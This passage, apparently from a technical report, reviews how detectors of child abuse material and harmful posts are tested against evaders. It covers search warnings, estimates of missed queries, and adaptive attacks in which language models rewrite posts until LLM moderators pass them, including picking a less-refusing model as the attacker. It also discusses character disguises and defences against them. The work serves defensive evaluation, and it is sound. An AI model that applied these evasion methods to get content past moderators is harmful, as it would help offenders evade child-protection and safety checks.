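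The share of Pornhub searches that triggered a warning fell over the trial, but rose when the site switched the chatbot off for 28 days in July 2023. The rise is weak evidence that the chatbot deterred some people, although the evaluators considered the period too short to analyze reliably. The long-term fall is harder to interpret because Pornhub kept changing its list of terms. New terms raise the share, while searchers who switch to unlisted words lower it.

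A service that keeps its old searches could separate these effects by counting each month's searches twice, once with the list from the start of the trial and once with the latest list. If the count falls by half on the old list but only by a tenth on the new one, many searchers have probably switched to words that moderators added later. If both counts fall by the same proportion, rewording is a less likely explanation, unless people have switched to words that neither list contains.

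### Did searchers move to Yandex?

A person who stops appearing in one search engine's records may have moved to another. Steel (2015) examined this possibility in *Web-based child pornography*, after Google and Microsoft introduced their restrictions and warnings in 2013. Yandex, a Russian search engine, did not do the same.

Steel compiled 72 English search terms strongly associated with CSAM and tracked how often people used them. CSAM searches on Google fell by 67%, while searches for adult pornography stayed steady. CSAM searches on Yandex did not change.

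The lack of a rise in searches on Yandex is evidence that few people moved there, because even a small migration should have been noticeable. Suppose Google had ten times as many of these searches as Yandex. If one in 20 of the searches Google lost had moved to Yandex, the volume there would have risen by about a third (10 × 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.34). But Steel cautions that people may have moved to Tor or file-sharing networks, which the study did not measure.

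The steady volume on Yandex also suggests that the 72 terms had not fallen out of general use. People may still have reworded their searches on Google, since only Google users had a new reason to avoid familiar terms. Deterrence and rewording would both reduce the terms' volume on Google and leave it unchanged on Yandex.

Steel's list partly protects against this error. Steel started with popular terms from 2009 and used the search engines' own tools to find related terms in use by 2014, so the list could include replacements that had become common. About a fifth of the most popular terms changed over those five years. The count would still have missed replacements that only a few people used or that were in another language.

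Searches began to fall in July 2013, when the British prime minister publicly demanded action, but Google did not launch its warning until November. Publicity may have frightened people away before they saw any message. The 67% fall therefore cannot be used to estimate the effect of a warning, even if every lost search represents someone who stopped.

### Estimating how many queries a detector misses

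All these studies would be easier to interpret if they estimated how many CSAM-seeking queries the detector missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged queries seldom provides this estimate, because so few of them seek CSAM. Latapy, Magnien and Fournier faced this problem in *Quantifying paedophile activity in a large P2P system* (2013), which studied eDonkey, a file-sharing network whose servers match queries against file names.

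A detector built from word lists flagged 207,340 of the 107 million queries in the 2007 data. Twenty-one specialists from police forces, child-protection organisations and security consultancies helped to check the results. In a random sample of 1,000 queries that the detector had not flagged, they identified one as seeking abuse material. That would imply about 107,000 missed queries, but because the estimate rests on a single case, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3,000 to 600,000. The detector could therefore have missed anywhere from 1% to 74% of the relevant queries.

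The researchers needed a sample in which missed queries were more common. For each flagged query, they took the last query from the same internet address in the previous two hours and the first in the next two hours. Someone who makes one query for abuse material is likely to make another, and may word it differently.

The specialists judged that 754 of 1,000 such neighbouring queries were searches for abuse material. The detector had missed 185 of the 754 (24.5%), so its estimated recall was about 75%. An estimated 1.39% of the queries it flagged were harmless. Using both error rates, the researchers concluded that about 0.25% of all queries on the network were searches for abuse material.

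The method undercounts misses because it examines neighbouring queries only from addresses that have already produced a flagged one. Suppose one group of searchers makes 100 queries for CSAM in a mixture of words, and the detector misses 25. A second group makes 50 queries, all in words that the detector does not recognise. The method leaves out the second group because none of its queries has a flagged neighbour, so it estimates a miss rate of about 25%. The true rate is 50%, since the detector missed 75 of the 150 queries.

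Latapy and colleagues acknowledge that 24.5% underestimates the detector's miss rate, but they saw no reason to expect a large error. A large error would not have mattered much for their main purpose, because even if the detector had missed half the queries seeking abuse material, those queries would have made up only 0.38% of the total. For someone testing the detector, however, the difference between missing 24.5% and missing 50% is serious, and a community with its own code words is a good reason to expect a large error.

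The researchers' privacy measures could have hidden more misses. Before the analysis, they deleted every word that came from fewer than 50 internet addresses, because rare words might identify someone. A code word that 40 people shared would have disappeared before the specialists saw the query. If the specialists then judged the remaining words harmless, the researchers would not have counted a miss.

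The eDonkey searchers also had no reason to react to this detector, because the researchers ran it on recorded queries and it blocked nothing. The 24.5% is therefore closer to a measure of ordinary variation in wording than of deliberate evasion. People who have just seen a warning might use unrecognised words more often.

A search company could adapt the method to measure that reaction. Reviewers would read all the later queries in a random sample of warned sessions that the detector had recorded as stopping. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 sessions appear to stop, but ten of those 80 continue with different search terms. If reviewers found 25 such sessions in a sample of 200, they would estimate that 70% of warned sessions actually stopped (80% × 175/200), with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way.

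To correct the Google result, reviewers would need samples from before and after the change, both in the countries with the new warning and in the comparison countries. They could then repeat the difference-in-differences calculation with the reworded queries included. They would have to work quickly, because Google kept the detailed data for that study for only 90 days. They would still miss people who began their sessions with unrecognised words, and any code words that the reviewers did not know.

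## Testing against evaders who can try again

People who see that a search or post has failed can reword it at once, but the studies of search warnings could not count the rewordings that worked. An adaptive test does count them. In such a test, a simulated or recruited evader sees the detector's verdict on each attempt and uses it to choose the next one. Static tests, such as the file-path experiment, test each edited text only once.

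### What a dozen attempts are worth

Suppose a detector has 90% recall on disguised texts, meaning it misses 10% of them, and an evader makes twelve attempts to get one message through. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of passing, all twelve fail with probability 0.9^12, or about 0.28. The detector would therefore stop about 28% of such evaders, and the other 72% would get the message through at least once.

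Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be much lower or higher than 72%. Some messages are harder to disguise than others. If half of all messages have no chance of passing and the other half have a 20% chance at each attempt, the average chance per attempt is still 10%, but only 47% of evaders succeed within twelve attempts. Resending exactly the same text helps even less, because most detectors give it the same score every time.

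Evaders succeed more often if they learn from each failure, and less often if failures are penalised. If the chance of passing starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points after each failure, 54% of evaders succeed within four attempts, compared with 34% if the chance stays at 10%. With a constant 10% chance, 72% succeed within twelve attempts, but this falls to 35% if each failure carries a 20% risk that the service closes the account and the evader cannot open another.

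A tester can't work out from a static recall figure how often evaders will succeed when they can retry, because that depends on how they react to failure and what they lose by failing. The tester has to run repeated attempts and should report the success rate after each one, so that an operator can see how much difference a limit on retries would make.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

The largest published test of this kind on harmful posts is *EvoHarmBench*, which researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in August 2026. They collected 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The writers of these posts had already disguised them. The five categories of post are advertising, gambling or fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam, and do not include CSAM.

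The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups of 5 to 25 similar texts. For each group, the simulated evader develops one rewriting strategy that has to work on all the posts, much as a forum member might write instructions for others to follow. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the group according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason.
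3. A language model compares each rewrite with the original and scores, from 0 to 1, how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
4. A language model reads the verdicts, reasons and scores, diagnoses what went wrong, and proposes a new strategy.
5. The program adopts the new strategy only if it gets a higher score than the old one on the same posts.

A strategy's score is the average of b × c over the group, where b is 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if the moderator blocks it, and c is the score for recognisable meaning. Suppose a group has four posts. Three rewrites pass, with meaning scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the moderator blocks the fourth. The strategy scores (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 4, or 0.45. The published success rate is the share of rewrites that pass with a meaning score of at least 0.5, which in this example is two out of four, or 50%.

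For seven leading language models, the table compares the share of unchanged posts they missed with the evasion success rate after twelve rounds.

| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
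| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The average success rate was 91.2% against smaller models that anyone can download and run. A static test would have been badly misleading for some groups. The moderators caught every unchanged post in one group that promoted gambling sites, but after twelve rounds they missed an average of 86% of the rewrites.

Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, but this does not mean a person would need only a few attempts, because each round tests a strategy on every post in a group. An average group has about 22 posts, and the program tries a starting strategy and up to twelve replacements, so the simulated evader can receive about 280 verdicts before settling on a final strategy. The 80.3% is the share of posts that a final strategy gets through with one rewrite each, not the chance that at least one of twelve attempts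 passes.

It is unclear how much of the rise from 38.4% to 80.3% came from the verdicts, because the unchanged posts had no machine rewriting. The difference therefore includes whatever a language model would have achieved on its first try. A fairer comparison would give the same model the same number of rewrites without showing it any verdicts. If the model reached 60% that way, the verdicts would account for about 20 of the 42 percentage points.

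The researchers also tested whether ordinary training data would help. They fine-tuned (further trained) three of the smaller models on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. The simulated evader's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one model and rose slightly against the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. This is evidence against relying on more of the usual data, but it doesn't show what training on the evader's rewrites would do, because the fixed collection of posts included none of them.

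### How much depends on the simulated evader

In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did all the rewriting, comparing and proposing of strategies. The researchers chose it partly because it was less likely than other models to refuse. They then kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator and tried other models as the evader. The success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5.

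The moderator was the same each time, so a supplier who tested it only against GPT-5.5 could have advertised it as nearly six times harder to evade than *EvoHarmBench* found. GPT-5.5 failed mostly because it refused, wrote something harmless or returned a warning for 79.5% of the posts. About 60% of its rewrites of the remaining 20.5% succeeded (12.3 / 20.5). Those were probably easier cases, since its success rate was 27% on spam and only 1% on abuse, but the figure suggests that GPT-5.5 would be a much stronger evader if someone got it to comply.

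The drop with Qwen3-32B is harder to explain. The replacement model also scored how recognisable the meaning remained, so it may have rewritten the text less well, scored it more strictly or both. Testers who want to compare evaders should change the rewriting model and keep the scorer fixed. They should also report refusals separately, because an offender can switch to another model if one refuses.

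Rewrites developed against one moderator often worked against another. The researchers took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them to the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the original moderator. An evader could therefore practise on a public model, where failure has few consequences, and then make one attempt on a service that closes accounts. A limit on retries would then give less protection than the earlier calculation suggests.

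### What the 80% figure leaves out

*EvoHarmBench* does not measure false alarms, so, as with NoisyHate, a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. GPT-5.5 may score better than GLM 5.1 partly because it blocks more of everything. A buyer cannot tell which is the better moderator without also testing both on harmless posts.

A language model that has seen the original post scores each rewrite for recognisable meaning, but its scores agree poorly with human judgement. When people checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation, they found the harmful meaning in 84% of those the model had scored as readable and 77% of those it had scored as unreadable. The researchers conclude that 80.3% is a conservative estimate, since the model scored many rewrites as unreadable that people understood.

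That conclusion depends on how many of the unsuccessful rewrites got past the moderator, which the study does not report. Out of 100 posts, the model counts about 80 successes, and people would reject about 13 of them, leaving 67. In the other 20, either the moderator blocked the rewrite or the rewrite passed but had a low meaning score. The true success rate would be 67% if the moderator had blocked all 20, and about 82% if all 20 had passed, since people would accept about 15 of them. The published figure of about 80% is conservative only if at least 17 of the 20 passed.

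Like the disguised posts from RedNote, these posts had already got past a platform's moderation, so the 38.4% miss rate should not be taken as the rate for all posts. They are also all in Chinese, whose writing system allows disguises that an alphabet does not. The program chose each strategy by its score on the same posts used for the reported results, so the strategies would probably do somewhat worse on new posts.

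The simulated evader had better information than most offenders because it received the moderator's reasons as well as its verdicts. The study is good evidence that static tests of a CSAM detector can miss large weaknesses. The 80.3% is not a forecast of how many offenders would get through, particularly with file paths or search terms, which contain far less text to rewrite.

### Tests of newer detectors

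Evaders also get through in more recent tests, though at very different rates. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that screen requests to AI systems. The detectors included GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the Alibaba study, and JEV, a commercial detector that returns probabilities for questions its operator sets in advance. The simulated evader could query the detector and adjust the text it added to a harmful request. It succeeded on 11 of 50 requests against GPT-6 Astra and 5 of 50 against JEV.

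With only 50 requests, sampling error alone gives a range of about 13% to 35% for GPT-6 Astra and 4% to 21% for JEV, so the difference could be due to chance. The texts, the permitted changes and the search program all differed from those in the Alibaba study, so the 22% figure is not evidence that newer models are more than three times as robust as the ones tested there.

Adding one fixed sentence to the requests got past 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks, more than the adaptive search did. Against JEV, the same sentence got past 9%, about the same share as the search. The sentence changed what the message asked for, and Li and colleagues point out that passing such a message is not necessarily a mistake. Even so, an adaptive search can find only the kinds of change that its designer built into it, so a low success rate may mean that the detector is strong or that the search is weak. Trying every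 known static edit as well takes little extra work and can expose some weak searches.

This study did measure false alarms. JEV flagged 27% of harmless requests, and the general language models flagged 9% to 17%. The harmless requests came from a set designed to resemble harmful ones, so the rates would be lower on ordinary traffic. JEV took 0.7 seconds per decision, while the language models took 4 to 24. That speed is useful to an operator, but it also helps an evader, since the adaptive search ran about eight times faster against JEV. An operator could offset this by limiting how many texts each account can submit.

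Updating a detector does not necessarily solve the problem. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2025 study of automated attacks on hate-speech detectors. The attacks included model stealing, in which an attacker uses a detector's answers to train a copy and then practises on the copy. The repeat confirmed the original findings overall, although the 2025 figures seem to have been slightly too high. OpenAI's newer moderation model was only slightly more robust than its predecessor.

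### People against algorithms

A language model may try things that no person would think of, or miss things that a person would try first. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, compared human and machine attempts directly. They recruited 43 crowdworkers to fool a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Participants could replace individual words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the review's meaning and grammar. After each change they saw the classifier's new verdict and its confidence. Colours showed which words influenced its verdict most.

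After three practice tasks, each participant worked on four reviews and had to try at least 15 changes on each. They earned $12.40 for a session the researchers had expected to take less than an hour, but participants needed 111 minutes on average for the final task. Four programs then attacked the same reviews, and other people rated all the results without being told the original sentiment.

The table shows how often each evader fooled the classifier and how often the successful reviews kept their original sentiment. Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of attempts that did both. It is not exact because the researchers left out reviews whose average rating was exactly neutral. The last column shows the average number of queries per success that kept the sentiment.

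| Evader | Fooled the classifier | Kept the sentiment | Both | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

When the text had to keep its sentiment, people fooled the classifier less often than any of the programs did. In a practice task that let them ignore meaning and grammar, they succeeded 86% of the time, so the restrictions made the task hard. Researchers with experience in language processing succeeded even less often than the crowdworkers. They may have followed the rules more strictly, but the result is still a reason not to assume that technical experts are the most dangerous evaders.

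The programs' results would look worse on a short text. In one negative review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", reversing the word's meaning. Readers still rated the review very negative, presumably because the rest of it was. A file name has no surrounding sentences to preserve its meaning after such a change.

The difference in queries matters more for a live service. Someone could make 11 attempts in an evening, while a program that made 140,956 would be easy to notice and block. But the 11 attempts don't include the queries that produced the coloured hints. The software measured each word's importance by removing it and rechecking the classifier's confidence, so colouring a 200-word review takes about 200 more queries. An offender who sees only whether a post has stayed up has no such hints and would probably need more than 11 attempts. Mozes and colleagues suggest limiting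 the programs to the same number of queries as people, which would be the most useful comparison for an operator deciding how many retries to allow.

### Four rounds against a hate-speech detector

The crowdworkers had less than two hours with the classifier. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained 20 annotators and paid them £16 an hour to work flexible hours over four months. The annotators wrote hateful and harmless texts designed to make a hate-speech detector misclassify them, and saw its classifications as they worked. After each of the first three rounds, the researchers added that round's texts to the training data and trained a new detector, which the annotators then tried to fool.

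| Round | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's discussion swaps the two columns for rounds 1 and 4, but only the order shown here is consistent with its totals.)

In round 4, after three updates, the annotators still got nearly a third of their hateful texts past the detector. That rate is per text, and an annotator who failed could write another. At that rate, at least one of six independent attempts would pass about 90% of the time. However, the annotators could choose any hateful message that seemed likely to work. An offender who wants to share a particular file has less freedom, because the text has to describe that file.

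In rounds 2 to 4, annotators got 18% of threats past the detectors, but 46% of messages with subtle or implied hostility. If the same pattern held for CSAM, someone hinting at material to readers who already know the code would be more likely to evade detection than someone who has to describe it openly to strangers.

The task changed between rounds, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure how much the detectors improved. In round 1 the annotators invented all their texts. In round 2 they received a list of known weaknesses, and in rounds 3 and 4 they looked for ideas in real hateful content online. Half the texts in the last three rounds were small edits that made a hateful text harmless or the reverse, made without seeing any verdicts from the detector. Vidgen and colleagues also believe that the annotators became more skilled, so the table may understate the detectors' improvement.

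The detector missed 35.1% of hateful texts in round 3, up from 29.7%, even though it had more training. In that round, the annotators began to borrow from real hateful communities. The rise fits the idea that community knowledge helps an evader, but the annotators' growing experience could also explain it.

In round 2, annotators who had found a weakness exploited it repeatedly by reusing a sentence and changing only the group it attacked. The researchers banned such templates because they made the data repetitive. The ban improved the training data but made the test less realistic, since an offender has every reason to repeat what works. A test meant to predict evasion should allow reuse and record how long each trick keeps working.

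The detectors also did much worse on texts by annotators whose writing they had not seen in training. Evaders evidently have personal habits that a detector can learn. The 41,255 texts in this study came from only 20 people, and a detector that has learned their habits may do badly on texts by anyone else. Testers should therefore keep all texts by some evaders out of the training data, and report the number of people as prominently as the number of texts.

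### Disguising a writing style without seeing verdicts

People can also evade detection without any feedback. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) studied software that identifies an author by writing style. They recruited participants online and used submissions from the 45 who had followed the instructions. Each participant supplied about 6,500 words of earlier writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words each, one trying to hide their style and the other imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The task took about an hour and paid up to $5.

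The participants were amateurs who knew little about such software and never saw its results. Yet when they tried to hide their style, the software's accuracy fell to about that of random guessing, although the best of the three methods stayed somewhat above it. Brennan and colleagues argued that skilled people who spent more time could hide their style even better.

However, some of the fall in accuracy could have come from a change of subject. They measured normal accuracy on the participants' earlier writing, where an author's texts often shared a subject, and compared it with accuracy on new passages about a set subject. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated the experiment with new participants. They had everyone write about the same subject and randomly assigned each person to hide their style, imitate McCarthy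 or simply write.

When the software had to choose among ten possible authors, it identified 36.6% of those who made no attempt at disguise, 21.5% of those who imitated McCarthy and 14.0% of those who hid their style. Random guessing would identify 10%. On the original participants' earlier writing, the same method was right 82% of the time even with 40 possible authors. The new subject and setting evidently caused much of the drop in accuracy, even for people who weren't trying to hide.

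The disguises still worked. The software did 26.6 percentage points better than guessing on undisguised passages but only 4 points better when people hid their style, a drop of about 85%. Machine-translating undisguised passages into Japanese and back reduced accuracy to 23.6%, almost as low as imitation did, with no effort from the writer. Each group had only 17 to 27 people, so the exact figures could easily differ in another sample.

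When volunteers test a CSAM detector by writing new file names to evade it, a control group should write new names for the same files without trying to evade it. Otherwise, the test may count errors the detector makes on unfamiliar writers as successful evasion. *EvoHarmBench* lacks a comparable control, which would be an evader that keeps rewriting without seeing any verdicts.

The high success rate is less relevant to CSAM, because people hiding their style could write anything about their neighbourhood that did not sound like them.

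### What paid volunteers share with offenders

Paid volunteers, like many offenders, are amateurs with limited patience. They use ordinary language, notice patterns in what fails and tend to stop after a few attempts. Most of the concealment in police files was simple, so volunteers may be a better stand-in for a typical offender than a program that makes thousands of queries.

Volunteers have much less at stake than offenders. None of these experiments appears to have paid people more for beating the detector, and none penalised them for failing. Offenders have a stronger motive to succeed, which makes them more dangerous than volunteers, but they also have more to fear from a failed attempt, so they can't experiment as freely. It's not clear which effect is larger. A tester could at least pay a bonus for each readable text that gets past the detector and end the session after a set number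 of failures.

Volunteers and offenders differ more clearly in how much time they have. A volunteer has an hour or two, or a few months of part-time work in the longest of these studies, while some offenders have used the same forums for years. Extra time helps evaders most when the detector doesn't change, because they can keep using every weakness they find.

What evaders learn from each other may matter more than either. Suppose one person in 20 can find a disguise that reliably gets past a detector. A test of volunteers working alone will measure a success rate of about 5%. But in a forum of 100 such people, the chance that at least one finds the disguise is over 99% (1 − 0.95^100), and that person can tell the others. The members' success rate could then approach 100% until the operator notices. The tester should therefore report the volunteers' success rate before and after they share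 what worked.

Volunteers working alone also have no group that shares their private codes. In the film-review study, strangers had to understand what the volunteers wrote, which ruled out the codes that forum members can use. Such tests therefore probably underestimate evasion within an established group, though they may be realistic for someone trying to reach strangers.

Recruiting offenders to attack a working detector would be unethical, and asking volunteers to write about real abuse would be hard to justify. A tester could instead teach volunteers an invented vocabulary for harmless objects and train a detector on file names that use it. Some volunteers would write file names and see whether the detector flagged them, while others would try to identify the objects from the names it missed. Over several weeks, the group could develop its own codes. This would show how quickly a community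 can evade a detector while its members still understand one another, although people who risk arrest might adapt at a different speed.

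## Strengthening a detector and testing it again

Once a test has shown which disguises get past a detector, its builder can try to make the detector catch them. Builders usually start with the simplest fix, converting look-alike characters back to ordinary letters, and later add new features, new training data and evidence from outside the text. Any of these changes can also make the detector flag more harmless items, which will look like an improvement if the retest is careless.

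### Converting disguised characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number, gives the Latin "o" and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter different numbers. A "zorbex" spelled with the Cyrillic letter therefore doesn't match the "zorbex" on a word list. Unicode also has normalisation forms, which *Data interference* (2025) describes as procedures for combining or decomposing characters. Someone building a detector might expect these to undo the disguise.

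Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a detector of AI-written text. When they replaced 20% of the characters with look-alikes, 41% of the machine-written texts escaped detection. Applying NFKC, a common normalisation form, left the figure at 41% because it does not convert letters from one alphabet to another. A simple lookup table of common look-alikes cut it to 2%.

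Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, went further with a Polish safety classifier, using a program that converts look-alike characters, turns digits back into letters, removes spaces within words and shortens runs of repeated letters. The table shows the share of the classifier's verdicts that each kind of edit changed.

| Edit | Without conversion | With conversion |
|---|---|---|
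| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Several combined | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The program reverses edits that the same researchers made, and they warn that the results do not extend to an evader who adapts. Spellings that people invent are harder to reverse because most use ordinary letters. Le and colleagues gave a BERT detector of toxic comments an added step that converts accented and look-alike characters to ordinary letters. The success rate fell from 56% to 4% for an attack that relies on look-alikes, but rose from 72% to 76% for human-written spellings.

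None of these experiments measured how many more harmless texts the detector flagged after conversion. The risk applies to file names because they often contain digits. If a program reads 2 as "z", 0 as "o" and 8 as "b", the harmless part number 20R8EX becomes "zorbex". Conversion can also garble words in other languages. The Russian word for litter consists of three letters that look like c, o and p, so it becomes "cop". A builder can reduce these errors by converting letters only in words that mix alphabets, and by giving the detector the original text as well as the converted one.

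### Features for distorted names: the León classifier

Al-Nabki and colleagues at the University of León designed their file-name classifier for names that offenders had already distorted. It replaces every digit with one marker and every special character with another, so "zor8ex" and "zor3ex" become the same string. What the classifier learns from a disguise that uses one digit therefore applies to the other nine, and it doesn't need to identify which letter the digit stands for. The codes for blocks and character types described in the first section then record where the letters and digits were.

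These codes help only when a disguise changes the type of a character, as in "zor8ex". The disguise "zordex" is all letters, so it gets the same codes as any harmless six-letter word, and the classifier can use only the letter runs that the disguise left intact.

The Spanish police supplied 90,000 names from seized disks, of which 37,648 remained after processing and removing duplicates. The researchers took 537,807 harmless names from the National Software Reference Library, an American catalogue of software files. They added the features one at a time. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and numbers of test names.

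| Representation of the name | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original name | 0.95 | 0.84 | about 0.9% |
| With markers for digits and special characters | 0.95 | 0.86 | about 1.0% |
| With block codes added | 0.95 | 0.89 | about 0.8% |
| With character-type codes added | 0.97 | 0.90 | about 0.7% |

(The published table swaps the labels of the two classes, and the paper's conclusion gives a rise in "recall" from 0.89 to 0.93 that is really a rise in F1.)

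With the full set of features, the classifier caught more illegal names and flagged fewer harmless ones. Its main result is an average class recall of 0.98, based on 0.97 for illegal names and 0.99 for harmless ones. Both figures could be lower in use. The researchers split the names 80 to 20 between training and testing but do not mention keeping each offender's names in the same set, so the classifier may have learned naming habits that recurred in the test. The names of software files are also easier to tell apart from those of CSAM than the names of family photographs or legal pornography would be.

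Nobody edited the test names to evade this classifier, so the 0.98 does not measure its recall against new, purposeful edits.

A separate classifier reads the folders, and the combined system uses the higher of the two scores. An evader then has to disguise both the name and the path, but a false alarm from either classifier makes the whole system raise one. The researchers also tried running the name classifier on every folder in a path and flagging the file if any folder looked suspicious. That version found only 55% of the illegal items and flagged 6% of the harmless ones. Errors accumulate with each check, so at a false positive rate of 1% per name, a path with six names has a 5.9% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.99^6).

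### Training on edited examples

A builder can also edit some of the training texts, keep their labels and retrain the detector. Kurita and colleagues did this with the same kinds of edits they used in their attack. The table shows the results for BERT on Wikipedia comments. The false positive rates are estimates based on the published recall and F1, assuming that 9.5% of the test comments were toxic, as in the whole dataset.

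| Test comments | Training | Recall | AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Ordinary | 60% | 0.901 | about 4.4% |
| Edited | With edited examples | 77% | 0.940 | about 7.6% |
| Unedited | Ordinary | 91% | 0.974 | about 7.9% |
| Unedited | With edited examples | 90% | 0.968 | about 9.1% |

After retraining, recall on edited comments rose by 16 points, but the false positive rate nearly doubled. The researchers set each detector's threshold to maximise F1 on its own training data, so they never compared the original and retrained detectors at the same false positive rate. AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, also rose, so some of the improvement is real. It is unknown how much recall would remain after tightening the threshold. On unedited comments, the retrained detector was slightly worse on every measure.

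This test also favoured the defence because the training and test edits came from the same methods and the same list of toxic words. In a harder test, Le and colleagues trained BERT on human-written spellings that ANTHRO had extracted from a separate collection of news comments. The average success rate of ANTHRO's attack fell from 75% to 35%. When the attack could also use TextBugger's invented misspellings, training helped less, and the success rate on toxic comments fell only from 82% to 72%. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings of the same pattern, in which models were well protected against the attack used in training and less so against others. Including edits in the training data does seem to matter, since further training on ordinary posts barely helped the models in *EvoHarmBench*.

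### Updating word lists from new cases

Conversion and retraining on misspellings do little to help a detector catch a new code word, which someone has to notice and add. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of one video game genre, found that nearly 40% of toxic passages on the Chinese network Weibo used altered wording. It proposes a weekly routine in which a program extracts newly frequent words, a language model classifies them as toxic or not in context, and people review the candidates.

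For CSAM, the reviewers would be police or hotline analysts. The new cases should not come only from the detector's own hits, which mostly contain vocabulary it already recognises. Image matching is a better source because it does not depend on file names. The names of matched files that the text detector missed are examples of disguises in current use.

Each word added to a detector's list can cause false alarms, and how many depends on where the detector runs. Suppose a candidate word occurs in 40 of 10,000 recent illegal file paths that the detector missed, and in 30 of a million harmless ones. On a seized disk with 3,000 such missed files and 7,000 harmless files, adding the word would produce about 12 more correct flags and probably no false alarms, so it belongs on the police list. On a storage service with ten such missed files among a million harmless ones, it would produce 30 false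 alarms and, on average, 0.04 correct flags, so the storage company should probably leave it out.

A builder can measure how quickly a list goes out of date by compiling it from cases up to June and testing it on cases from July onwards. Dividing the cases at random would hide the problem, because new words would appear in both halves.

### Adding evidence from outside the text

Hash matching still works on a renamed file. If a text detector catches 60% of disguised illegal files and hash matching independently recognises half of all illegal files, the two together catch 80%, with hardly any extra false alarms. But all the improvement is in known images. Recall on new images is still 60%, so a tester should report recall on new images separately.

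An image classifier can help with new material, but it costs more. Suppose it has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the text detector has 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either detector does | 92% | 6% |
| Flag only if both do | 48% | 0.05% |

An evader has to defeat both detectors under the "either" rule, but only one under the "both" rule. The "both" rule would therefore let an innocuous file name hide a picture that the image classifier had recognised. A police force searching one suspect's disk might accept the false alarms of the "either" rule. A large storage service could not accept them, and might use the text score only to decide which images reviewers examine first.

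### Guarantees against a fixed number of edits

The repairs so far work best against edits that the builder expected. Certified robustness guarantees that no edit of up to k characters, expected or not, changes the verdict on a given text. Trying every edit quickly becomes impractical as k grows. With an alphabet of 40 characters, a 32-character path has about 2,600 variants one edit away and roughly three million within two.

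Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid this search by calculating the most that a single edit can change the output of a convolutional network. Let m be the margin between the scores of the winning class and the runner-up, and G the largest possible change in that margin per edit. The verdict is then safe for

k = ⌊m / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. A margin of 2.6 with G = 1 guarantees the verdict against any two edits.

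They tested the method on AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. The network classified 74.8% of the items correctly. For 38.8% of the items, the classification was correct and guaranteed not to change under any one edit, and for 13.9% the guarantee covered two edits. The guarantee misses many safe items, since trying every possible one-edit change showed that 62.1% were safe.

The training needed for guarantees can greatly reduce accuracy. On sentences from film reviews, ordinary training gave 87% accuracy and no guarantees, while training for guarantees gave 67%. Always giving the same answer would score 56% on this task. Short texts are also harder to certify. In the review data, sentences with a guarantee averaged 127 characters and those without averaged 98. Many file names are far shorter than either average.

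Another method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a text, deletes words from each at random and takes a majority vote on the copies. Huang and colleagues obtained guarantees for a median of two to eight word edits, depending on the dataset, and lost at most about five points of accuracy. With two classes, their formula becomes

k = ⌊ln(1.5 − v) / ln(p)⌋

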